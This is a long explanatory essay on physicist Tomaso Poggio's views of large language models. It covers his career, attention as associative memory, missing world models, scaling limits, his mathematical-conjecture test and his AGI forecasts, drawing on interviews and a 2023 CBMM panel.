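# Tomaso Poggio on large language models, understanding and the road to general intelligence

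## Who Poggio is and how ChatGPT changed his expectations

Tomaso Poggio (born in Genoa in 1947) is a physicist who became one of the founders of computational neuroscience, which studies the brain as a system that computes. He has worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1981, studying vision, the mathematics of learning and the nature of intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has often spoken and written about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind it. He regards them as a real form of intelligence, though not a human one. He thinks they lack a model of the world, doubts that making them bigger will give them one, and wants a theory of why they work.

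### From fly vision to a theory of learning

After a physics degree at Genoa, Poggio spent ten years at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he and its director, Werner Reichardt, studied how flies see and steer. In an autobiographical chapter, *Tomaso A. Poggio* (2014), he recalls that equations fitted to a fly fixed in a flight simulator could predict the path of one free fly chasing another. His preference for theories that experiments can test goes back to this work.

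In 1973 Poggio met David Marr, a young theorist of the brain, at MIT's AI laboratory. Their long conversations in the spring of 1976 led to a joint paper on "levels of analysis", which Marr's book *Vision* later made famous. A complex system, on this view, needs to be explained at several levels. For stereo vision, the computational level describes the problem (recovering depth from two slightly different images) and the facts about the world that make it solvable. The algorithmic level describes the procedure for matching points in the two images, and the hardware level describes how neurons or transistors carry it out. Marr stressed that these explanations are largely independent, much as a programmer can ignore the details of the chip.

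Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called the absence of learning from this scheme "a surprising omission" and placed learning above computation. He reasoned that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build the machine without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. AI engineers are in much the same position with language models today. Interviewers usually call learning his fourth level, but the 2012 list has five, with evolution at the top. Joel Leibo, one of the colleagues whose comments he printed at the end, asked whether evolution wasn't just another learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone would completely describe a system at either of the new levels.

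By then Poggio had been working on learning for a long time. Poggio and Girosi, in *Regularization Algorithms for Learning That Are Equivalent to Multilayer Networks*, published in 1990, treated learning from examples as a problem of approximating a function. Suppose a machine has examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ. Infinitely many functions pass through those points, and most of them are useless in between. Regularization picks the function f that minimises

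Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖Pf‖²

The first term penalises errors on the examples. The second penalises roughness, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for smoothness. In the standard case, the best f is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each example. One can draw this sum as a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output. Engineers call such a network shallow, and one with many layers deep. Poggio waited until he had this theory before applying learning to practical problems in computer vision, graphics, the detection of cancer from gene data, text classification and driving.

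Poggio's later work is most closely tied to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT. At its tenth-anniversary meeting, he said the center started in September 2013 with money from the US National Science Foundation (CBMM, 2023). Its mission, according to the Poggio Lab site, was to understand what intelligence is, how the brain creates it and how machines might replicate it. The center seems to have ended, as its home page now mentions "the ending of CBMM" and lists no further events.

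Poggio also has ties to the industry he criticises. According to his profile at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, his former doctoral students and postdocs include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amnon Shashua, who founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Poggio sat on Mobileye's board and was involved in starting, or investing in, DeepMind.

### Language models, scaling and AGI

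A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Mandal and Sengupta (2026), in *Beyond Big Data*, compare it to the word suggestions on a phone, except that a language model may use the previous 500 words to choose the next one.

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Backpropagation passes this error backwards through the network to work out how each connection should change, and the program adjusts all the connections slightly. It repeats this word by word over a large part of the internet. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the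 text and predicts again from the longer text. In his January 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), Poggio contrasts this scheme, called autoregressive training, with giving a machine a whole book and correcting it only on the last word. He counts the steady supply of small, checkable tasks among the reasons these models learn so well.

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates each piece of the input to the others through a step called attention. Chatbots such as ChatGPT get a second round of training based on people's judgements of their answers.

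Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (its adjustable connections), data and computing power while keeping the basic method. Researchers found that as these grow, prediction error falls along fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws. In a panel discussion transcribed by CBMM (2023), Hassabis said he had seen these laws starting to hold four or five years earlier. He realised then that the leading systems were coming to depend on heavy engineering and becoming less like the brain.

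Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people set the threshold differently, and Poggio has changed his own. In 2023 he spoke of a machine "indistinguishable from a human", and in January 2026 of intelligences better than ours. Any date he gives for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which of these he meant.

### A record of being early and being wrong

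Poggio has followed AI for half a century, and he told Brain Inspired that he got one very big thing right and another wrong.

Poggio was right about learning. Around 1990 he began saying that machine learning would become the common language of computer science, but he says his computer science colleagues at MIT started to listen only in about 2010. He finds their resistance logical enough, because since the 1950s the researcher's job had been to write a smart program, and machine learning requires something else. He told Lupi (2023), in *Understanding AI*, that in the 1990s "only few people, like me" believed in it. He was early for a field like computer science, but the host of Brain Inspired reasonably objected that neural network researchers had been advocating learning for years, and Poggio agreed.

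Learning machines could do little at the time. In the late 1990s Poggio rode through the centre of Stuttgart in a self-driving Mercedes, with computers filling the boot and a driver keeping both hands near the wheel. His group had trained a pedestrian detector on "as many as 200 examples". It made about three errors every ten seconds, which was a good scientific result but too unreliable for use on the road, and the company's management cancelled the project.

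Poggio told Brain Inspired that he "was a skeptic" about deep networks and that "I was wrong". One reason he gives is that shallow networks worked as well as deep ones until roughly 2008 or 2010, so he saw no reason to switch. Another is a puzzle that he and the mathematician Steve Smale were left with after writing a review of learning theory in about 2003. The visual cortex has many layers, but the theory gave no reason to want more than one. He felt stuck without an answer, and he did not take up deep networks in earnest until he had one.

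The remaining reason was that Poggio did not believe the brain could run backpropagation, so he kept it out of his models. His layered model of object recognition used more or less random pieces of images as its visual features, and real training happened only in the last layer. He still thinks he was right about the brain, in a sense, and he has since worked on a version of backpropagation that neurons might be able to run. But he concedes that it was a mistake to base his engineering decisions on a fact about neurons.

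Poggio put this scepticism in writing in the May 2012 paper on levels, where he called deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction despite their current popularity". The line appears in a list of approaches that he thought irrelevant to understanding how *brains* learn. He was not predicting that the networks would fail as products, and he noted in the same paper that layered systems were doing better in several engineering applications. Still, the timing was bad, because that autumn a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual contest on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to deep learning.

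Poggio now says that ImageNet did not surprise him much, though he puts the gain over earlier techniques at about 20 per cent, "which is a lot". He had been building layered vision systems himself, so a better one could come as little surprise. That makes his account compatible with the word "distraction", though the two fit a little awkwardly, and he is recalling events from more than thirteen years earlier.

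Poggio took a while to notice the transformer, and like many others he did not grasp its power until ChatGPT came out and he could converse with it. He calls it a big surprise of his career. "I would have not dreamed to be at this point", he told Brain Inspired, because he had expected everything to go more slowly. He added that he might still turn out to be right in the end, and he still expected AGI to be decades away.

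I don't think this record shows that he is a poor judge, because he saw the importance of learning when few computer scientists did. But his big mistake came from trusting theory and biology over what engineers were getting to work, and many of his doubts about language models also come from theory and biology.

### The first reaction, March 2023

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research asked its scientists what to make of it. In the resulting article, *What powerful new bots like ChatGPT tell us about intelligence* (2023), Poggio says that there is "an infinite number of different forms of intelligence" and that engineers have been inventing some of them since the first computers. He counts ChatGPT as one of these forms but says "it is very far from human intelligence."

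Poggio still did not believe that people could make something indistinguishable from a human, and he thought it was a long way off. But for the first time in his life, he saw "a small, nonzero chance that it may happen in the next year".

No such machine appeared that year, but this does not count against him, because he had given it only a small chance. No result could have counted much either way, since he gave no number and did not say what would qualify as "indistinguishable". If typed conversation is enough, as in Alan Turing's famous test, he accepted fairly soon that machines had passed, telling Brain Inspired by January 2026 that language models are certainly intelligent by that standard. If he meant a machine that matches people in everything they do, his first sentence still holds. The remark does show a change of mind, because he had expected slow progress for decades and could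 no longer rule out a sudden advance.

### Where his statements come from

The English-language sources for Poggio's words vary in reliability. In the McGovern article of March 2023, a staff writer chose the quotations. Lupi's interview of 29 June 2023, for the magazine of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, is in question-and-answer form. The panel of 7 October 2023 is available as a full transcript. Poggio chaired it, with Hassabis, Hinton, Sutskever, the computer-vision researcher Pietro Perona and the investor David Siegel. Perona replaced Shashua, who could not attend because of the war in Israel.

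The Brain Inspired interview of 14 January 2026 is the longest and most candid of the sources on Poggio's career. Its transcript is rough (his co-author Girosi appears as "Jirozzi"), so individual words in it are not fully reliable.

Some of the wording in Poggio's 2026 writings may be a language model's rather than his own. *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026), a draft that he began circulating in January and revised in March, names Gemini and ChatGPT on its title page. According to a note, Poggio gave the model a raw intuition or a rough technical note, got a draft back, and iterated with the model. He says the core ideas are his, but complains that the model kept softening his more radical claims, such as that scaling laws alone "will hit a wall", so he had to roughen the text again. The draft is therefore better evidence of his views than of how he would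 word them. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) opened a series of essays on 10 January that draws on the same book, so some of the model's phrasing may well appear there too.

Poggio then made two appearances in Rome. The first was a radio episode dated 15 April, Rai Play Sound's *Brilliant machines or perfect illusions?* (2026), and the second was a public dialogue on 27 May, CBMM's *New frontiers between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2026). For each, CBMM posted a Google translation into English of the programme description, which someone other than Poggio wrote. These descriptions can show which subjects came up but not what he said about them.

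## What he says language models understand and what they lack

Poggio thinks language models are intelligent but lack something basic. He grants that they pass the Turing test, and he told Brain Inspired in January 2026 that they are the first intelligences besides their own that people have been able to study. He compares this to genetics, where biologists learned a great deal about human genes from the genomes of the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*, and he expects comparing intelligences to be useful in the same way.

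He had proposed such a study at the October 2023 panel. Researchers would first compare behaviour, using the controlled experiments that psychologists run on people, and then compare internal workings. As an example of a difference that such experiments can find, Hinton said that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest relied heavily on texture to classify pictures, while newer generative models rely on it much less. According to the CBMM transcript, Poggio conceded that the different intelligences might share no principles, though he believed they did. By January 2026 he was surer, writing with Gabrieli that natural and artificial intelligence "cannot be unrelated".

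The comparison with genomes has a weak point. A fly gene can tell us something about a human one because flies, worms and people descend from a common ancestor, but language models and brains don't share one. A model may resemble a person simply because it learned from human writing. But at the panel, Sutskever said that artificial networks and brains represent things more similarly than one would expect in vision as well as in language, and learning from text can't easily explain the similarity in vision.

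Poggio treats consciousness as separate from intelligence. The full title of CBMM's interview with him, *DeepMind CEO's Former Mentor*, includes "AI is Intelligent, Not Conscious". He speculated to Brain Inspired that consciousness may not be efficiently computable, meaning that no computer could produce it in a reasonable time. He compared this to weather forecasting, where each extra day of accuracy requires far more precise measurements. He also wondered whether the older parts of the brain might be harder to simulate than the cortex, but called this "science fiction" and thought a program could probably describe the brain. The weather comparison has a gap. Forecasting a particular storm is hard, but computers routinely simulate realistic storms, and a conscious machine would not have to match the exact future of any particular brain.

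### Attention as associative memory

Poggio traces the abilities of language models to a very old mechanism, associative memory. On the Poggio Lab site, he and his colleague John Gabrieli Buchet describe it as storing associations between patterns and retrieving them by similarity. For example, a smell can bring back the memory of a whole kitchen.

The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen published a simple mathematical version in 1972. The memory holds pairs of patterns, a cue xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, each of them a list of numbers. Given a new cue x, it returns

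y = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The product xᵢ · x is large when the new cue resembles the stored one, so the answers with the best-matching cues dominate the sum.

Attention does something very similar, argues Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*. For each piece of text, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys like labels on files, and the values like the files' contents. The model compares a query q with every key kᵢ and gives each value the weight

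wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / σ²) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / σ²)

It then adds up the values in those proportions. For example, in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the query for "it" might score 2 against the key for "trophy", 1 against "suitcase" and 0 against "because" (with σ set to 1 and the other words left out). The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value for "trophy" therefore gets about two-thirds of the weight in what the model retrieves for "it".

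Attention is closely linked to Poggio's earlier work. If all the queries and keys have length 1, then q · k equals 1 − ‖q − k‖²/2, and each attention weight becomes a smooth bump centred on a key. These are the bumps of his 1990 theory with Girosi, apart from the division that makes the weights add up to one. Poggio treats the feed-forward network, the other main part of a transformer layer, as a second memory of the same kind. It looks things up among patterns learned in training, while attention looks them up in the text the model is reading.

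An experiment supports the algebra. A small image-recognition transformer with both its parts replaced by memory units of Poggio's type got 75.1 per cent right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, compared with 75.6 per cent for the ordinary transformer. It trailed by 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points on two harder sets. So memory units can replace the transformer's parts in small vision networks with little loss of accuracy, but the experiment involved no text. Poggio also has a stake in this history, because it includes his own papers of 1973, 1975 and 1990.

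Before ChatGPT, Poggio's description of models as memories was partly a criticism. In the summary of *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, a memo he updated in July 2022, he likened deep networks to look-up tables and wrote that they "are not powerful enough" to account for language or logic. He added that a look-up table could become a powerful computer if it could carry results from one step to the next. Less than four years later, in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) classified the transformer itself as a programmable computer. They were answering the common charge that language models only stitch likely phrases together.

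The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, consists of a table of rules and a tape to write on. A language model can use its own output as the tape, because every word it writes becomes part of what it reads next. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write down 1,410 (47 × 30) and 282 (47 × 6), read them back and add them to get 1,692. Given enough tape, such a machine can in principle run any program, but training may fail to find the right program.

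### What he says is missing

Poggio considers transformers capable machines, so his complaint must be about what they learn in training. He starts from evolution, with an account that the associative-memory paper calls speculative. In this account, the first nervous systems have only fixed reflexes, such as fleeing at a certain sight. Later, experience can adjust the reflexes, and evolution chains them into longer circuits. Language comes last, but language models start with it. One of the rough notes behind his draft lectures reads, "Language is just a subtitle track for a world model". Someone who reads only a film's subtitles can retell the plot without knowing what the actors look like.

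In the opening pages of the lectures, Poggio writes that language models have mastered syntax and rhetorical structure but lack a world model, which he describes as the grounding in physical reality "that allows a primate to understand gravity without words". The headings in two chapters, "World Models Before Language" and "What Is Missing in LLMs?", list several gaps, including the world model, lasting memory, causal reasoning, exploration and symbol grounding.

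MIT researchers found the first gap in a language model that could navigate Manhattan. When they blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random, the model's performance collapsed, according to Quanta Magazine. A driver with a street map in mind would have gone round the blocked streets. The model had apparently learned separate guesses about individual corners, which worked well only while the streets stayed the same.

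The headings on memory mention context windows and a "Memento" condition, apparently after the film about a man who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In a Poggio Lab interview, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas says that the best models can now hold roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings* at once, which no person can do. But he says that when a user tells a model to stop doing something or change plan, it does worse once the window fills up, because all the earlier text is still there and the model loses track of what has changed. He concludes that a longer window does not give a model long-term memory.

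The rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "Causal Ladder" are, from bottom to top, noticing that two things go together, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened otherwise. A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding up the needle won't prevent it. Perona made a related argument at the 2023 panel. He said that correlations are enough for prediction, but that a machine that is to change the world has to understand causes, which requires being able to carry out experiments. His students had built software that recognised about 100,000 species and did so better than any naturalist. But he said no machine came close to "a lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting an experiment.

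Exploration appears in the heading "From Diligence to Exploration". A diligent learner can copy a route through a maze that someone shows it. To find a shorter route on its own, it has to try different turnings and remember which ones worked. Poggio made a similar distinction on Brain Inspired when he guessed at how learning evolved. He suggested that an animal that learns from correct answers still needs reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, to discover anything. This gap looks narrower than the others because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the models try many solutions to a problem and learn from the ones that work.

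Symbol grounding is the problem of how words get their meaning from something other than more words. Poggio discusses it under the heading "Maps Without Territories". A person could read everything ever written about lemons, and learn that they are sour and that sour things make people wince, without tasting one.

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) give a similar list in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. They want to add actions, compositional structure (building complex things from simpler parts) and episodic memory (memory for particular events).

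### Can text stand in for a body?

Agüera y Arcas agrees that language models have a gap in memory but rejects most of the other criticisms. He thinks people invented language to share what is in their heads, so text is a compressed form of their world models, and a machine that reads it receives information about the world by another route. According to Buchet, who interviewed him for Poggio's lab, Agüera y Arcas thinks complaints about world models, grounding and causality are overstated or "have been outright disproven".

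Hassabis was more cautious at the CBMM panel. He said that five years earlier the panel would probably have discussed how to ground AI through robot bodies or simulations, but that "there is this other way to do it". The internet, he said, held far more information than anyone had realized. He suggested that some grounding also comes from human feedback, because the people who judge a chatbot's answers live in the physical world. A rater who has burned a hand on a stove will mark down an answer that treats hot metal carelessly. That seems partly right, but feedback corrects only the mistakes that raters happen to see, and the model receives their judgments without the experience behind them.

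Perona said at the panel that at least some of what people know has to come from having a body. A member of the audience gave the best argument for this. He said that language models have language before movement, the reverse of the order in evolution, and that nobody was close to building a robot plumber. He added that he could not describe in words what he senses and does when he handles an object. Text won't contain that knowledge if people can't put it into words.

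Sutskever and Hassabis thought the difficulty was mostly a lack of data. Sutskever said robots had been too expensive to produce much of it, but that this was changing and robotics would look very different "in a few years". Hassabis expected realistic simulations and large groups of robot arms to supply the missing data, and saw no reason to treat bodies as a special case, since language had been so hard as well.

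### The book as an experiment

Poggio wrote the draft lectures with Gemini and GPT, and in his note on the collaboration he says the work "confirmed" his hypothesis about world models. He concludes that the model "possessed language, but not truth". It wrote fluently about world models, he says, but could not check the text for consistency without his guidance, and it could invent a citation as easily as summarise a theorem.

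The collaboration is limited evidence for his view, and he himself calls it a "data point". He held the view before he started, and he gives no count of the errors and no comparison with a human co-author. It also dates from around January 2026, and the leading models have changed since then.

A bigger problem is that the failures he describes may have little to do with lacking a world model. A primate that understands gravity without words can't check a theorem or a reference either, and people with good world models misremember citations. The polite tone he kept having to undo could come from training on human ratings, which may well reward politeness. His experience does show that an expert could not trust these models to check a technical book in early 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of why.

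### Reasoning or recall?

At the CBMM panel, Sutskever asked whether a chatbot that solves a difficult mathematics problem has reasoned or has seen something similar in its enormous training data. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge what models understand. People post a brilliant answer, others try a slightly different question, and the model fails. Hinton used to test GPT-4 by logging off and on again and asking a slightly varied question. He expected this to stop working once models could read about such experiments on the web.

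Hinton still thought the models did more than recall. He had asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. It replied that the energy scales are very different but that both are chain reactions, in which released energy speeds up the release of more. Most people, he said, find no answer at all. This is one example, and a similar comparison may exist in print. Even so, the answer is hard to explain as mere syntax, because GPT-4 had to pick out a causal process that two very different objects share.

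Hinton's other argument was about few-shot learning, which means learning a new task from a handful of examples. People seem to need far less data than machines, but Hinton said that researchers had been comparing MIT undergraduates with networks that had no prior training. Most of the difference disappears, he argued, when the student is compared with a large language model that has already learned a great deal. This answers the criticism that the models learn slowly, but it doesn't show that their prior learning includes a sense of how objects behave.

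Agüera y Arcas saw signs that LaMDA, a chatbot he tried at Google in 2021, could do more than recall its training data. In the Poggio Lab interview he calls it really dumb compared with today's models, but says it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a new concept that a user had just defined. The new concept is the best evidence, since a model can't recall a term that someone has just made up. But all three tasks involve only text, so they don't show whether the model could tell at a glance that a stack of plates is about to fall.

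At the panel, Hassabis called such systems "lumpy intelligences". His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was better than the world champion but could still do strange things in an unfamiliar position. He blamed the way these systems are trained, and said people can't have such gaps in their knowledge because they learn differently. The Manhattan model failed similarly when the streets changed. But AlphaGo did not work with language, so learning from text can't be the only cause.

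## Whether scaling alone leads to general intelligence, and how soon

Poggio doesn't expect bigger models alone to fill these gaps. In his 2026 draft lectures, he says that scaling laws alone will hit a wall, which he counts among his more radical claims, and he presents the draft as a "counter-narrative to the 'scale is all you need' crowd". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the slogan was once popular enough to appear on T-shirts. Marcus has campaigned since 2022 against the idea that scaling up language models would be enough for AGI.

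### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who doubts the current path to AGI may mean that scaling alone will stop producing progress, that transformers will stop improving, or that AGI is far away. None of these implies the others. A better training method could keep transformers improving after scaling had stopped helping, and a new design could bring AGI within two years even if transformers had reached their limit.

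Poggio is firmest on whether scale alone is enough for general intelligence. He and Gabrieli put it more mildly in January 2026, writing that AI driven by engineering intuition and brute force works for now but is "likely unsustainable". He says he wants the book to contain "the falsifiable conjecture", but this one is hard to falsify as it stands because he has not said which measure will stop improving, or when.

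He is less definite about the transformer. One heading in the lectures is "The Limitation of Fixed-Depth Architectures", and another describes the transformer as "Read-Only". A transformer passes every word through the same number of layers, however hard the question, and its connections don't change while people use it. But Poggio and Buchet had argued that a model that writes down its intermediate steps can in principle run any program. Writing down the steps also gets around the fixed depth, because a longer calculation takes more words and each word brings another pass through the layers. So he can't mean that transformers are limited in principle.

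His theory doesn't set a hard limit on scaling either. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, argue that any function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into simple functions of a few inputs each. Deep networks with a matching structure can then represent it without the exponential growth in parameters known as the curse of dimensionality. If that is right, the obstacle has to lie in training. Poggio told Brain Inspired that a network could easily learn each simple function from its own inputs and outputs, but that learning the whole chain from only the first inputs and the final outputs may be difficult. A child who saw long-division problems and their answers, but never the steps in between, would have the same trouble. Adding parameters doesn't supply the missing steps, and this seems to be the best argument for his view that scale alone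 isn't enough.

Many researchers shared his doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought current methods unlikely to lead to AGI, according to a news story reposted on Slashdot. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is working on designs beyond the transformer, goes further than Poggio. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun said in mid-2026 that current language models aren't intelligent at all, because real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training for it. Poggio doesn't object to calling the models intelligent and doubts only how far they will advance.

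### What a wall would look like

The formula behind the scaling laws helps to show what hitting a wall could mean. For a model's prediction error L and computing power C, the usual form is

L = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. With α at 0.05, close to an early published estimate, ten times the computing power lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the computing power. A "wall" could therefore mean that the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay, with the law still holding perfectly. It could also mean that the curve flattens, or that the error keeps falling but useful new abilities stop appearing.

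"Unsustainable", the word in his essay with Gabrieli, fits a rising bill best, while "hit a wall" suggests a curve that flattens.

### The conjecture test

Poggio came closest to naming a test at the October 2023 panel, when he asked whether existing language models, or successors such as GPT-5, would be able to state a new, non-trivial mathematical conjecture within five years. A conjecture is a statement that someone believes but has not proved, and Poggio stressed that he was not asking for a proof.

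Sutskever answered with a question: "Are you sure that the current model cannot do it?" Poggio admitted that he wasn't.

According to the CBMM transcript, Hassabis described three levels of creativity. The lowest is interpolation, in which a system averages what it has seen, as when it draws a new cat after seeing many cats. The second is extrapolation, which goes beyond the examples. His example was AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised human experts in the program's 2016 match in South Korea. The highest is invention, which AlphaGo would have reached by inventing a game as good as Go. His other examples were Picasso's cubism and a great mathematician's new conjecture. He guessed that the systems of the day couldn't invent in this way and that something was still missing, but he didn't think invention was magic and expected later systems to manage it.

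Poggio said, "I agree with Demis." It isn't clear how much of a prediction this was, because Poggio had asked about the next five years and Hassabis had mostly answered about the present.

Sutskever thought existing networks were clearly creative, though not as creative as the most creative people in history. He found conjectures a tricky example because a model can already guess. Poggio then asked whether a model could invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Sutskever objected that this was different from a conjecture and "a pretty high bar", which was a fair objection because most mathematicians who publish conjectures never start a new field.

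Hinton said he had spent a long career hearing what neural networks would never do, including prove theorems. He said they might not yet produce profound conjectures, but that didn't mean they couldn't in 20 years. Sutskever added that the brain, itself a neural network, proves that this is possible. Hassabis allowed one exception, something non-computable in the brain, and Poggio agreed. But Poggio then said he had been asking about existing paradigms, meaning transformers and language models, so his "no" applied only to those and left open what other machines might do.

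Sutskever's remark about guessing recalls Graffiti, a program the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s. It compared numerical properties of graphs (points joined by lines) and printed inequalities that no known example broke. One was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. A program with no language model had thus produced a non-trivial conjecture 35 years before the panel, so Poggio's test was too easy if taken literally. Requiring a system to invent group theory would have made the test far too hard.

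### Proving and proposing

Poggio had not required the machines to produce proofs, but they could soon do that too. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems and writing out the proofs in ordinary language.

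People had set those problems, so the proofs don't show that a machine can pose a good one. Proving probably advanced first partly because a program can check a proof line by line, while no program can reliably tell whether a conjecture is worth studying. Siegel had made a similar point at the panel when he asked how anyone would benchmark creativity.

However, proving also involves proposing new statements and objects. A long proof requires stating intermediate results before proving them, and finding a counterexample requires thinking of an object that nobody has described. In May 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models rework the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. A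 system that can find such a method could very probably also state a non-trivial conjecture. If Poggio's test is read literally, models should therefore pass it well before the five years end in October 2028.

Hassabis's third level is different because it requires a new question or concept that other people take up. The Olympiad proofs and the new way to multiply look more like very powerful extrapolation, because people chose the problems.

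### Do these systems count as scale alone?

At the 2023 panel, Hassabis described a method he thought could already solve many scientific problems. When a problem has far too many possible answers to try one by one, a model that has learned even roughly how the problem is structured can guide the search towards the rare answer that works. AlphaGo used this method to find moves, and DeepMind's AlphaFold used it to predict the shapes of proteins. Hassabis said his company was also applying it to theorem proving, but that people still had to supply the hypothesis and frame the question.

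Developers have since built much of this recipe into language models. They train the models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and run them as agents that work through many steps and use other software. Proof checkers can reject false arguments, and every proof that passes is a new, reliable example that did not come from the internet. These methods go beyond scaling in the strict sense.

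So Poggio can fairly say that scale alone did not produce these mathematical results. But this is a rather weak claim, because reinforcement learning and search also improve with more computing power, and no success could refute him if every addition to the 2022 recipe counts as something other than scale. His claim would be stronger if he named an ability that today's methods will not reach at any size. The results also reveal little about whether the transformer will stall, because the companies publish few details of their newest designs.

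### Forty years, perhaps fewer

In about 2015, Poggio attended a meeting in Puerto Rico that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to organise. Poggio told Brain Inspired in January 2026 that the organisers had asked those present when something like AGI or superintelligence would arrive. The average answer was about 25 years, and his own was 50. Ten years later, with 40 of those years left, he said of his forecast, "I think I probably keep it". He added that AGI might now arrive sooner, depending on what one wanted from it.

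The average guess in the poll works out to about 2040, and Poggio's own to about 2065. He has hardly moved his date despite his surprise at language models, though a surprise that large should normally make a forecast earlier. His aside that it "may happen faster" suggests that he felt this too, but he didn't give a new date. He also wasn't sure how the poll had worded the question, so it is unclear exactly what he was predicting.

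One of his reasons is the history of self-driving cars, which he has followed since his rides in Stuttgart. He remembers people at Uber in about 2015 expecting autonomous driving within six months. In January 2026 there were driverless taxis in San Francisco and a few other cities, but no car could drive everywhere a person could. He said that what remains is probably "this last 1%" of reliability, which may take a long time.

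The arithmetic of long tasks supports his view. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore determine whether people can leave the system unsupervised.

But driverless cars have also shown that a machine can be useful long before it works everywhere. By the spring of 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in a handful of American cities. Mistakes in driving are also unusually serious, because a collision can't be undone, whereas a model working on a proof can fail a thousand times without harm as long as one attempt passes the checker. The analogy with driving therefore fits surgery or plumbing well, but mathematics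 or programming badly. It supports the view that progress towards a machine that can do everything will be slow, but it is much weaker evidence about progress in research.

### A wager is not a forecast

Poggio's other reason resembles Blaise Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that it is rational to live as if God exists because someone who wrongly lives otherwise loses everything. Poggio, who also defends the value of theory with a similar wager, said there is "no point in betting" that a superintelligence will take over within three to five years. He thinks it is much better to bet on a long period in which people work with machines and improve their own intelligence.

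Suppose p is the chance that superintelligence comes soon. Let g be what people gain by planning for a long collaboration if it comes late, and s what they gain by preparing for an early arrival if it comes early. Planning for collaboration is the better choice when

(1 − p) · g > p · s

If preparation is useless, s is zero and the plan for collaboration wins at any p below 1, even 0.9. The wager therefore gives no reason to think that p is small. Similarly, people save for retirement without predicting that they will reach old age.

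The wager is also a weaker guide to action than it looks, because preparation may help. If s is 100 times g, preparing is the better choice once p exceeds about 1 per cent. Pascal's own argument was about guarding against an enormous loss, which favours preparing. Poggio may leave this out because he doubts the danger. In June 2023 he told Lupi that he saw no real existential risk and worried more about misinformation.

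### The rival forecasts

In interviews in 2025, Hassabis predicted AGI around 2030. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a hard test for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test requires invention, his third level of creativity, so he still considers invention part of AGI even though he expects AGI soon.

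Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has long given about a 50 per cent chance that what he now calls "minimal AGI" will arrive by 2028. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Typical people don't derive general relativity, so a machine could meet Legg's standard but not Hassabis's. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast with Hassabis used a still more demanding definition, AI that is smarter than humans at just about everything, which is close to the "better than us" that Poggio was discussing in January.

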